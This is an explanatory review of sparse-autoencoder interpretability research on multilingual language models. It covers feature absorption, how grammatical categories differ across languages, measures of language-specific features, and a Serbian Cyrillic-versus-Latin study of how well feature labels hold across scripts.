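A general feature can also miss its concept where a more specific feature fires, because the specific feature has taken over its role. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

Consider an invented example with a general "plural" feature and a specific feature for the word "children". Let **p** be the direction for plural number and **c** the direction for everything else about "children". Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. Since "children" is always plural, its activation vector includes **p** + **c**. An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

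| | Value of "plural" feature | Direction of "children" feature | Value of "children" feature | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | **c** | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | (**p** + **c**)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

Both versions are exact, but training favors the second because it uses one active feature instead of two and has a smaller penalty. The "plural" feature still fires on "houses" and "friends", and its examples are all plural nouns, but it now means "plural, except for *children*".

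The language model still represents "children" as plural, but that information is now part of the "children" feature, where someone studying the "plural" feature would not look for it.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that two common kinds of sparsity constraint favor absorption in a setting like this one. The constraints apply to each input separately, so they reward an SAE for using fewer features on "children" even if this makes the "plural" feature inconsistent across words. Jin and colleagues added a penalty that compares many inputs at once, which reduced absorption without worsening the reconstructions.

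Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption with artificial data. They trained an SAE on four known features, and it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the SAE's unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

They then found the same thing in a language model. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the information.

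To check that the model used this information, the researchers had it name the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature affected its answer far more than removing any other feature. After they erased the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases in which the general feature did not fire at all and one other feature clearly dominated. All of this evidence from language models concerns the first letters of English words. Grammatical concepts have the same kind of hierarchy, since every instance of "children" is plural, but these experiments did not measure how often absorption affects them.

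### A hypothesis about plural features in several languages

Absorption could make a feature cover different cases in each language even though it looks clean in all of them. None of the studies described here tested this hypothesis.

It requires specific features that differ from one language to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that many features do belong to particular languages, mostly in the middle and late layers, and that people can interpret them. Suppose a model's SAE has a general plural feature along with features for certain kinds of plural in each language:

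| Language | General plural feature fires on | A more specific feature fires instead on |
|---|---|---|
| English | "houses", "friends" | Irregular plurals, such as "children" |
| German | *Häuser* ("houses"), *Frauen* ("women") | Dative plurals, such as *Häusern* |
| Turkish | *evler* ("houses"), *kitaplar* ("books") | Plurals with a possessive ending, such as *evlerim* ("my houses") |

The general feature would cover only regular plurals in English, plurals outside the dative in German, and plurals without a possessive in Turkish. A fluent reader of all three languages would still find only plural nouns among its examples. Its precision would be perfect in each language, and the label "plural nouns, several languages" would look right. Removing the feature might leave the model's handling of other plurals largely intact.

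The gaps may be larger in more common languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on English, so the dictionaries had more opportunity to learn specific features for English words. Absorption could then make the general feature miss more plurals in English than in Turkish. But their SAE for Llama-3-8B reconstructed Turkish less well than English, which could cause other misses in Turkish.

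To test the absorption hypothesis, researchers could measure the feature's sensitivity separately for each type of plural noun in each language. Where the feature did not fire, they could look for another active feature whose direction includes a plural component, erase that component, and check whether the model still treated the noun as plural. Absorption would not explain the misses if they were scattered at random or if no other feature carried the missing information.

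## What it means for languages to share a concept or a feature

To test a plural feature across languages, researchers have to know which words count as plural in each. English speakers say "three houses", but Turkish speakers say *üç ev*, with the noun in the singular. A plural feature that doesn't activate on *ev* here matches Turkish grammar, even though the phrase refers to more than one house. So before asking whether languages share a feature for a concept, researchers need to decide what the concept is in each language.

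### How grammatical concepts differ

All the main concepts in the 23-language study raise this problem.

Because Arabic has a dual, as in *sanatāni* ("two years"), its plural normally starts at three, while the English plural starts at two.

In Turkish, which lacks grammatical gender, the pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it". Brinkmann and colleagues note that in languages with grammatical gender, nouns with the same meaning often differ in gender, even within a language family. Milk is masculine in French (*le lait*) and feminine in Spanish (*la leche*). Such pairs make good test items because the meaning is constant. A feature for feminine grammatical gender should fire on *leche* but not on *lait*, while a feature for female people or animals should fire on neither.

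Mandarin verbs do not change for tense. The particle *le* after a verb marks an action as completed, a distinction linguists call aspect. It often appears where English would use the past tense, but it can also appear in sentences about the future, as in *míngtiān wǒ chīle fàn jiù zǒu* ("tomorrow I'll leave once I've eaten"). A feature that fired on English past-tense verbs and on Mandarin *le* might look like a past-tense feature but track completion instead. Checking whether it fires on *le* in the sentence about tomorrow would help distinguish the two, as would checking whether it fires on English "was sleeping", which is past but not completed.

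### Categories of a language and concepts for comparison

Linguists have long argued over whether grammatical categories are the same across languages. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, distinguishes two kinds of concept that often share a name. A descriptive category belongs to one language, and linguists identify it by criteria from that language's own grammar. A comparative concept is a definition that linguists invent to compare languages.

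For example, Haspelmath defines a dative case as a marker whose functions include marking the recipient of verbs such as "give", when the language marks the recipient differently from the thing given. The Russian Dative fits this definition. So does the Finnish Allative, despite its name, while the Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of eastern Russia, does not. (The capitals show that a term refers to one language's category.)

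Two categories can fit the same definition and still differ in other ways. The Spanish Future can also express probability but not habit, whereas the Future in Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, can express habit but not probability. Both are future tenses by Haspelmath's definition, which requires only that future time be a prominent meaning. On this view, they are similar in that respect but not the same category.

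If Haspelmath is right, a feature that fires on both English and Arabic plurals shows that the model represents something the two have in common, but not that it treats them as one category, since it could have other features for what is particular to each. Haspelmath also holds that comparative concepts are not psychologically real and that speakers do not need them. This may not be true of language models. A model learns many languages with the same parameters, so it could save capacity by representing only once what the languages share, as Brinkmann and colleagues suggest.

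Other linguists reject the distinction. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, argues that comparative concepts are simply categories that apply across languages. Either way, a researcher who calls a feature "plural" in several languages needs a definition that determines which words should activate the feature.

### Where the answer key comes from

The 23-language study used the labels in Universal Dependencies as its definitions. Universal Dependencies' *Introduction* describes a universal inventory of categories that allows extensions for particular languages. The project's guideline on grammatical number, *Number*, lists 11 values, including a dual, a "paucal" for a few things and a "count plural" for forms used after numerals. Bulgarian has a count plural in *tri stola* ("three chairs"), while "chairs" without a numeral is *stolove*. *Stola* descends from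 an old dual, but under the guideline, annotators should not label it as one because it no longer has anything to do with the number two.

These labeling decisions are reasonable, but people could have made different ones. A note in the Universal Dependencies guideline for Ancient Hebrew says the dual "should maybe be dropped or merged" with the plural. If annotators merged the two in Arabic, a feature that fires on both would match the labels better, even though the model hadn't changed.

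The labels also limited which concepts the study could find. Its six-language minimum excluded any category present in fewer than six languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found more overlap for concepts that more of the languages have, such as grammatical number.

### Why a count of languages can mislead

A feature shared by many languages is more impressive if the languages differ in structure. Linguists call the study of such differences typology, and the title of the 23-language study describes its languages as "typologically diverse". *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) distinguishes variety, the number of languages in a set, from disparity, how different they are. Sorting the 23 languages by family gives a rough idea of their disparity:

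| Family | Languages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Persian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian | 15 |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic, Hebrew | 2 |
| Austroasiatic | Vietnamese | 1 |
| Austronesian | Indonesian | 1 |
| Japonic | Japanese | 1 |
| Koreanic | Korean | 1 |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 1 |
| Turkic | Turkish | 1 |

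Indo-European languages make up 65% of the sample, which includes no language native to the Americas or sub-Saharan Africa. By comparison, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that Indo-European languages made up 38% of the 219 languages in 51 multilingual benchmarks, and described even that as a concentration.

The imbalance matters most for gender, because all the languages in the sample that have grammatical gender are Indo-European or Afro-Asiatic. The feature that was influential for gender in 15 languages is therefore evidence about only two families. It would still be notable if Arabic or Hebrew shared a gender feature with French.

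Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, examined 110 papers that described their languages as typologically diverse and found no shared definition of the term. For each paper, they used a database of linguistic properties to calculate the average distance between its languages in sentence structure. On this scale, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese.

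The least diverse set was English, French and Spanish, and the most diverse was North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. Sets of more than 30 languages all averaged between about 0.6 and 0.7, so adding languages did little to raise the average. Larger sets included more grammatical variety, but the gain leveled off at about 40 languages.

An unbalanced set of languages can distort an average. Ploeger and colleagues reanalyzed a test in which a model matched sentences with their translations. The average over 41 languages was 77%, but 28 of them relied strongly on suffixes. When the researchers grouped languages by how they inflect words and gave each group equal weight, the average fell to 65%. Similarly, a sample could inflate the average overlap between features if most of its language pairs are related. In the 23-language sample, 106 of the 253 possible pairs (42%) consist of two languages from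 the same family.

Family is itself only a rough guide to structure. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, found that for 32% of the languages in a large grammatical database, the most similar language belonged to another family. They recommend choosing languages by grammatical distance instead. In their method, the distance between two languages is

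$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,m}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of grammatical properties considered (209), *n* is the number recorded for both languages, and *m* is the number on which they differ. The division by *n* compensates for gaps in the records.

For a plural feature, the most relevant property is how a language marks the plural. Turkish adds a suffix, Indonesian can repeat the noun, and Arabic often changes the vowels inside the noun, as in *kitāb* ("book") and *kutub* ("books"). Swahili changes the beginning of the noun, as in *kitabu* ("book") and *vitabu* ("books"). Four languages that differ in this way would be a harder test of the feature than ten that all use suffixes.

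### Overlap between lists of features

The average overlap between pairs of languages can be high even when few features are common to all of them. The 23-language study measures overlap by intersection over union, which compares lists of influential features. Suppose the three most influential plural features are 1, 2 and 3 in English, 2, 3 and 4 in Spanish, and 3, 4 and 5 in Turkish. English and Spanish share two of four distinct features, an overlap of 50%, and so do Spanish and Turkish. English and Turkish share only one of five, or 20%, and it is the only feature that all three languages share.

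The measure also ignores rank within each language's top 32 features and excludes every feature below them. More importantly, it records that a feature helps to predict the plural in two languages but not which words activate it. A feature could help in English because it fires on nouns and in Turkish because it fires on verbs with plural endings.

### Entropy across languages

Other researchers have looked for features that belong to one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues used a method called SAE-LAPE, where LAPE stands for "language activation probability entropy". It starts from *p*ₖ, the share of tokens in language *k* on which a feature fires. Dividing each *p*ₖ by the sum over all languages gives shares *p*′ₖ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

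$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy is zero if the feature fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. Here are three invented features in three languages:

| Feature | Turkish tokens | Spanish tokens | Korean tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 |
| C | 40% | 19% | 1% | 0.70 |

Andrylie and colleagues then required a feature to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. They assigned it to every language in which it fired at least half as often as in the language where it fired most often, and called it language-specific if only one language qualified. By this rule, feature C is specific to Turkish, although it fires on almost one in five Spanish tokens.

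They applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in 15 languages. Among about two million features across all layers, they found 540 that were language-specific and 503 that several languages shared. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, whereas the language-specific ones tended to come later.

Andrylie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to label each of the 540 features from its 40 strongest examples, then tested each label on 100 other examples. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, 85% of the predicted firings were correct, but the labels predicted only 64% of the actual firings. They attribute the missed firings to the choice of examples. The strongest examples may come from only one or a few languages, so the label leaves out weaker firings in other languages.

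Some features also responded to languages other than their own. A "Turkish" feature fired on verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. Two Korean features had labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But to pass the thresholds, these features must have fired on more than a tenth of all Korean tokens and in nearly every Korean text. Few of those texts can have been about King Sejong, so the labels seem to describe only the strongest firings.

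### Differences in average activation

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the strength of a feature instead of how often it fires. Their score for a feature *s* and a language *L* is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where μ is the feature's average activation in *L*, and γ is the mean of its averages in the other languages. They calculated it from the same 100 sentences in ten languages, so differences in topic could not explain the results.

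Feature 13788 in Gemma 2 2B is much stronger in Chinese than in nine other languages, but it is not exclusive to Chinese. Its average activation was 16.51 in Chinese, 4.69 in Japanese, 2.49 in Korean, 1.98 in Thai, 0.52 in Vietnamese and 0.18 in Arabic, and zero in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A language's score is its average activation minus the mean of the other nine. For Chinese, that mean is 1.10 and the score is 15.41. The score for Japanese is 2.28.

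A strong feature can get a high score even if two languages share it. Suppose a feature averages 100 in French, 90 in Spanish and zero in the other eight languages. Its score for French is 100 − 90/9 = 90. A feature that averages 50 in French and zero everywhere else scores only 50. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature with the second-highest score for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

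Deng and colleagues tested what their features responded to by mixing languages, rather than labelling the features. GPT-4o wrote five short sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and the researchers replaced the noun with its translation. The Spanish feature barely activated on a French or Korean noun alone, but activated more strongly when the noun ended a Spanish sentence. The French and Korean features activated less on the same nouns in that position than when the nouns stood alone. So these features respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as to the word itself, and someone reading highlighted words without their context could misjudge what the features represent. The test was small, but unlike a list of top examples, it changed one thing at a time.

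### A model built for many languages

The largest of these comparisons, Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, covers 61 languages. It describes SAEs for Tiny Aya, a model designed for more than 70 languages. In the main version of the model, about 76% of the 16,384 features were "universal", meaning they fired across many writing systems. About 6% were specific to one writing system and 1.4% to one language, and the rest were mixed.

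The count of language-specific features depended heavily on the method. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. When the researchers called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its firings were in one language, Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 such features. Correcting for how many features each language activates reduced the total to 226. Irish still accounted for 93 of these, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none.

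Most features probably fire in many languages, although this finding comes from one layer and one training run per model version. The exact share is less certain. About 140 features were active on a typical token, more than twice the 64 that the SAEs used in training, and Cohere Labs warns that some weak features may therefore count as universal.

A feature can also be "universal" without meaning the same thing in every language. One that fired on plurals in English and on commas in Thai would qualify. The researchers had a language model label the features, but many labels did not match the example on which the feature fired most strongly. One feature labeled as Japanese politeness fired most strongly on a Tamil token. The researchers therefore presented only labels they had checked by hand.

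### Features from separate models

When languages share a model, they also share its parameters and vocabulary, and that sharing alone could produce common features. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose avoiding this problem by using models that are each trained on only one language. They would train an SAE on each model, run the same sentences through the models in translation, and pair features whose activations rise and fall together. If the models independently learned similar features, the paired features should be strongly correlated.

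This plan has no results yet, and one of its controls would not work. As a baseline, Zhou and Salhan propose shuffling the order of one model's features before pairing them. But their method finds the best set of pairs whatever the order, so the score would not change. They also propose shuffling the sentences, which is a proper control because it breaks the link between translations. Even then, translated sentences share names, numbers and punctuation as well as grammar. Zhou and Salhan expect to find features for numerals and punctuation in every model, and these could produce a good score even if the models share no grammatical concepts.

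### A feature for plurals and duals

Suppose a feature fires on English plurals, Arabic plurals and Arabic duals. Under the Universal Dependencies labels, every dual would count as a false alarm if we scored the feature as a plural detector, but the feature could be a perfect detector of something else. It might respond to any noun form that is not singular, or to the idea of more than one thing. Or it might combine two unrelated patterns, one for plurals and one for Arabic duals.

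More plurals and duals from English and Arabic would not help, since all three explanations predict that the feature fires on them. Words on which the explanations disagree would be more useful:

| Test item | Any non-singular form | More than one thing | Plurals plus Arabic duals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English "scissors", for a single pair | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| *ev* in Turkish *üç ev* ("three houses") | Silent | Fires | Silent |
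| Czech *lidstvo* ("mankind"), grammatically singular | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Slovenian dual *glasova* ("two voices") | Fires | Fires | Silent |

The Slovenian test needs a control. If the feature also fails to activate on the ordinary plural *glasovi* ("voices"), it may not work in Slovenian, and its failure to activate on the dual would mean little.

Spelling could also explain the Arabic duals. One common plural ending, *-īn*, and one dual ending, *-ayn*, are normally written with the same two letters because Arabic text leaves out most vowel marks. The feature might respond to those letters. To check, researchers could try *kutub* ("books"), a plural without the ending, and *sikkīn* ("knife"), a singular noun that ends in the same letters. If the feature fires on *sikkīn* but not on *kutub*, it is responding to the ending.

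If the feature passes these tests, other features in the dictionary may show how the model distinguishes duals from plurals. A second feature that fires only on duals, in both Arabic and Slovenian, would suggest that the SAE represents a dual as "more than one" plus "exactly two". The first feature would then have the single meaning "more than one", and the duals among its examples would not be errors.

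## Whether features and labels hold when language and script change

An English sentence and its Turkish translation differ in vocabulary, grammar and spelling, so if a feature fires on only one of them, any of these differences could be the reason. In Serbian, researchers can change the spelling of a sentence while keeping its words, grammar and meaning the same. *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (Marovac, Avdić and Milošević, 2023) describes Serbian as the only European language that formally has two alphabets and whose speakers use both. Each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent, so the word for "houses" is *куће* in Cyrillic and *kuće* in Latin.

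A language model, however, splits the two versions into entirely different tokens. A feature that responds to particular tokens or letters should fire on only one version, while a feature that responds to houses, or to plural number, should fire on both. Karne (2026) first used Serbian this way in *One Language, Two Scripts*, with 30 sentences. Karne's larger follow-up study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, also tests labels.

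### Sentences, paraphrases and the people who checked them

For the larger study, Karne took 300 English sentences from FLORES+, a collection with professional translations, in roughly equal numbers from news, instructional and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Comparing Russian with Serbian Cyrillic tests the effect of changing the language but not the script.

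Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script. That makes 300 × 4 × 3, or 3,600 texts.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning of the original and read naturally, and they corrected those that failed. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes. A typical correction changed one to three words.

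In each language, both speakers judged the same 100 sentences, which allowed Karne to measure their agreement. The measure was Gwet's AC1, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

Here *p*ₐ is the share of sentences on which the two speakers agreed, and π is the average of the shares that each flagged for correction. For Russian, both accepted 87 paraphrases, both flagged 2, and they disagreed about 11. So *p*ₐ is 0.89, π is 0.075, *p*ₑ is 0.139 and AC1 is 0.87.

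| Language | Agreement | Gwet's AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 1.0 | Not given |
| Russian | 89% | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Serbian | 77% | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Cohen's kappa is better known, but it is misleading when people give nearly everything the same answer, because it then counts most of their agreement as chance. It ranks the Russian speakers below the Serbian speakers, although the Russian speakers agreed more often. The perfect English score is also weaker evidence than it seems, since only one of the 100 shared paraphrases needed a correction.

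The weaker agreement on Serbian matters little for the main results, which use the professional Serbian translations, not the paraphrases. The Russian paraphrases matter more because they helped determine which features the study tested.

### Overlap between the features of two texts

Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, and used an SAE with 16,384 features at each layer. For each text, Karne recorded which features were active on the last token. At layer 31, about 22 features were active per text.

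The study compares two texts using the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which Brinkmann and colleagues used for lists of influential features. If two texts activate 22 features each and have 12 in common, then 32 different features are active on at least one of them, and the overlap is 12/32, or 0.375.

The last column of this table uses the same assumption of 22 features per text to translate the study's averages into approximate counts:

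| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 of 22 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | About 0.65 | 17 of 22 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 of 22 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 of 22 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 of 22 |

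Changing the alphabet altered the active features less than rewording the sentence did. Karne's earlier study found the same pattern in five Gemma models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The overlap in active features averaged 0.58 between the two Serbian scripts, 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.28 between unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

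A model might have learned to link two scripts by seeing the same sentence in both during training. To limit this effect, the earlier study also compared a sentence in one script with a paraphrase in the other, a pairing that rarely occurs in training text. The overlap was still 0.47.

The most demanding comparison is between English and a Russian paraphrase, which have only their content in common. Their overlap averages 0.39, three times that of unrelated sentences, and peaked at 0.57 somewhat below the middle of the network. This is hard to explain without features that work in both languages.

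"Content" is a broad category, though. A sentence about Zbigniew Brzezinski advising John F. Kennedy keeps both names and the topic of politics when translated into Russian, while an unrelated sentence probably has neither. Some of the overlap may therefore come from features for names, numbers or topics rather than features for what the sentence says about them. Comparing the sentence with a different one about Kennedy would help separate the two. The overlap also does not show what any individual feature represents, which is what labels are meant to describe.

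### How often labeled features miss a translation

The second half of *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests individual features in four steps:

1. Find every pair of a feature and a sentence in which the feature fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase.
2. Look up the feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Labels were available for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, and the main results use ones written by Claude Sonnet.
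3. Have a language model sort the labels, and keep only those that describe content. This removed a third of them, mostly labels about spelling, formatting or particular tokens.
4. Check whether the feature also fires on the other versions of the sentence.

The miss rate for a language is the share of qualifying pairs in which the feature does not fire on that language's version of the sentence. If 200 pairs qualify and the feature does not fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version in 70 of them, the miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic is 35%. This rate covers every sentence on which the feature fired in English and Russian, whether or not the sentence contains the concept in the label. The miss rate in a sensitivity test instead covers every occurrence of the concept.

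| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

In deeper layers, features became more reliable on reworded English and less reliable on Serbian. At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian rate. The two scripts had indistinguishable miss rates at layer 16, but by layer 53 features missed Cyrillic about a third more often than Latin.

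When Karne replaced the sentences with unrelated ones, the same features stayed inactive 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the layer and version, so they were not firing on everything. The lower figures come from layer 16, where the features fired on roughly one unrelated sentence in five. Some of the apparent successes at that layer may therefore be accidental.

The script gap persisted across labelers, topics and model sizes. When Gemini wrote the labels instead of Claude, the ratio at layer 53 was 1.36, and every topic from travel to politics showed a Cyrillic disadvantage. In the latest layers tested, the ratio was 1.33 for Gemma-3-12B and 1.18 for Gemma-3-1B. The smallest model also missed Serbian far more often, in 54% of pairs. Karne found similar overlap results in a Llama model, but the miss rates come only from Gemma models.

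The gap remained when Karne skipped the sorting step and kept every label. It therefore reflects when features fire and does not depend on their labels.

### How the choice of features affects the comparison

The study tested only features that had already fired in English and Russian, which biases the comparison against Serbian even if features fire equally often in both languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 features fire on a sentence in all three languages, 20 fire only in English and Russian, and 20 fire only in English and Serbian. Selecting the features that fire in English and Russian gives 80, all of which fire in Russian by definition, but 20 of which (25%) do not fire in Serbian. Selecting the features that fire in English and Serbian reverses the result.

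The real comparison is less extreme because it uses a different Russian text from the one used for selection. Still, a feature that fires on a Russian paraphrase is likely to fire on the Russian original too, so we should treat the gaps between Serbian and the other languages as upper bounds.

The ratio between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, because neither version was used to select the features. The selection used English, which is written in the Latin alphabet, and Russian, which is written in Cyrillic, so it did not clearly favor either script. If anything, one might have expected Cyrillic to benefit, because the features had to fire on Russian.

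The choice of languages also limits how far the results generalize. English is Germanic, Russian and Serbian are Slavic, and all three are Indo-European. A feature that keeps its meaning between Russian and Serbian might do so much less reliably in Turkish or Korean, for which the study has no data.

### Reading only the last token

In a model like Gemma, a token's activation vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. But that token is often just a full stop. A feature for airports could fire on the Serbian word for "airport" mid-sentence but not on the last token. The study would then record a miss, although someone who looked at the highlighted words would see the feature working as labeled.

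In the overlap analysis, Karne also tried taking the average or maximum of the activations across all tokens instead of using only the last token. Only the last token cleanly separated related from unrelated texts. That is a good reason to use it for comparing texts, but a feature that was inactive on the last token may still have been active on earlier ones.

Distance from the end can't explain every miss. One feature labeled "airport" did not activate on the Cyrillic version of a sentence whose English original ends with "and it has an airport".

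Reading the last token would be a poor test of grammatical features, because a plural feature should fire on a plural noun, not on the full stop several words later. The step that sorted the labels also had no separate category for grammar, so the results mostly concern topics such as diseases, ceremonies and political leaders. The Serbian pairs would be well suited to testing grammar if researchers looked at the nouns themselves, because every Cyrillic *куће* has a matching Latin *kuće*.

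### Sixty misses checked by hand

A miss is evidence against a label only if the sentence contains the concept that the label names. To see how often it does, Karne examined 60 misses, 15 from each of the four layers, with the two Serbian scripts about equally represented. Each came from a different feature. Converted from percentages to counts, the answers were:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
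|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label describe the feature's top activating examples? | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Is the labeled concept in the sentence that the feature missed? | 25 | 10 | 25 |

Of the labels, 92% fitted the top examples at least partly, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. The sample is small, so the 58% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 70%.

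The 35 cases in the "yes" and "partly" columns are misses in the ordinary sense, though some are debatable. In one clear case from the study's published examples, a feature labeled "mice" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

In the other 25 cases, the feature fired in English and Russian on a sentence without the labeled concept, but correctly did not fire in Serbian. These are false positives in English and Russian, so they show low precision in those languages rather than low sensitivity in Serbian. In a published example that seems to be of this kind, a feature labeled "historical events" fired on a sentence about a photographer who died after being taken to a medical center.

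We can't simply reduce the miss rates by 42% to allow for these cases, because Karne did not check the pairs in which the feature fired. Suppose 100 pairs include 24 misses, which is about the Serbian average. About 14 of those misses (58%) would involve the labeled concept. If 90% of the other 76 pairs also contain it, that adds 68 pairs, and the miss rate among pairs with the concept is 14/82, or 17%. If only 58% of them contain it, the rate stays at 24%. We can't tell from the hand check alone which rate is closer to the truth.

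The study's author made all 60 judgments alone and could see the layer and script in each case. Some judgments must have been difficult. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners, which may or may not describe an emergency. A second reader who wasn't told which script each case used would have shown how much the figures depend on who makes the judgments.

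The 92% figure matters most for manual inspection. All 60 features had failed to fire on a translation of a sentence that activated them in two other languages, but someone checking their labels against their top examples would have had reason to reject only five.

### Why Cyrillic might do worse

Since the two Serbian versions have the same words and meaning, the gap between them must come from how the model or the SAE handles the script. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model saw most often in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in recent web crawls, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. By one estimate, Serbian usage is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, which revises the assumption in Karne's earlier study that the two were about equally common.

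Averaged over the four layers, the miss rates follow the same order, at 10% for English, 15% for Russian, 22% for Serbian Latin and 26% for Serbian Cyrillic. But four points are weak evidence of a trend, especially because the selection favored English and Russian. The figures also describe the web in general, not Gemma's training text.

Serbian Latin may have a further advantage because Croatian and Bosnian, which differ little from Serbian, as Marovac and colleagues note, normally use the Latin alphabet. *BERTić* (2021), which presents a language model for this group of languages, lists a web collection of 1.25 billion words for Croatian and a comparable one of 0.49 billion for Serbian. The training data of a model trained on the web therefore probably contains much more Latin-script text resembling Serbian than the 70:30 estimate suggests.

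Tokenization is another possible cause. Gemma splits Serbian Cyrillic into about 2.3 tokens per word, compared with 2.0 for Serbian Latin, so a word in the middle of a Cyrillic sentence is more tokens away from the end, where the study looked for the feature. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, which makes tokenization a weak candidate. The study did not repeat this calculation for the miss rates.

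The SAE might also be at fault. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent rarer, language-specific patterns weakly or lose them. The language model could then represent mice equally well in both scripts while the SAE's "mice" feature captured them in only one. Alternatively, another feature may have fired instead, as happens in feature absorption. Karne did not check which features were active in place of the missing ones.

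### A study that found script-bound features

The high overlap between Serbian scripts seems to conflict with *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). Verma and colleagues used software to romanize (convert to Latin letters) FLORES+ sentences in nine languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. They then looked for language-specific features using SAE-LAPE, Andrylie and colleagues' method for picking features with low entropy across languages.

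Verma and colleagues ran the method separately on the original and romanized sentences and compared the resulting lists of features. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the romanized lists had almost nothing in common with the English ones. For Hindi, even removing the accent marks from the romanized text changed most of the features.

They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the spelling. This changed the lists much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap with the original lists was often above 0.7. Verma and colleagues conclude that these features respond mainly to the written form of a language.

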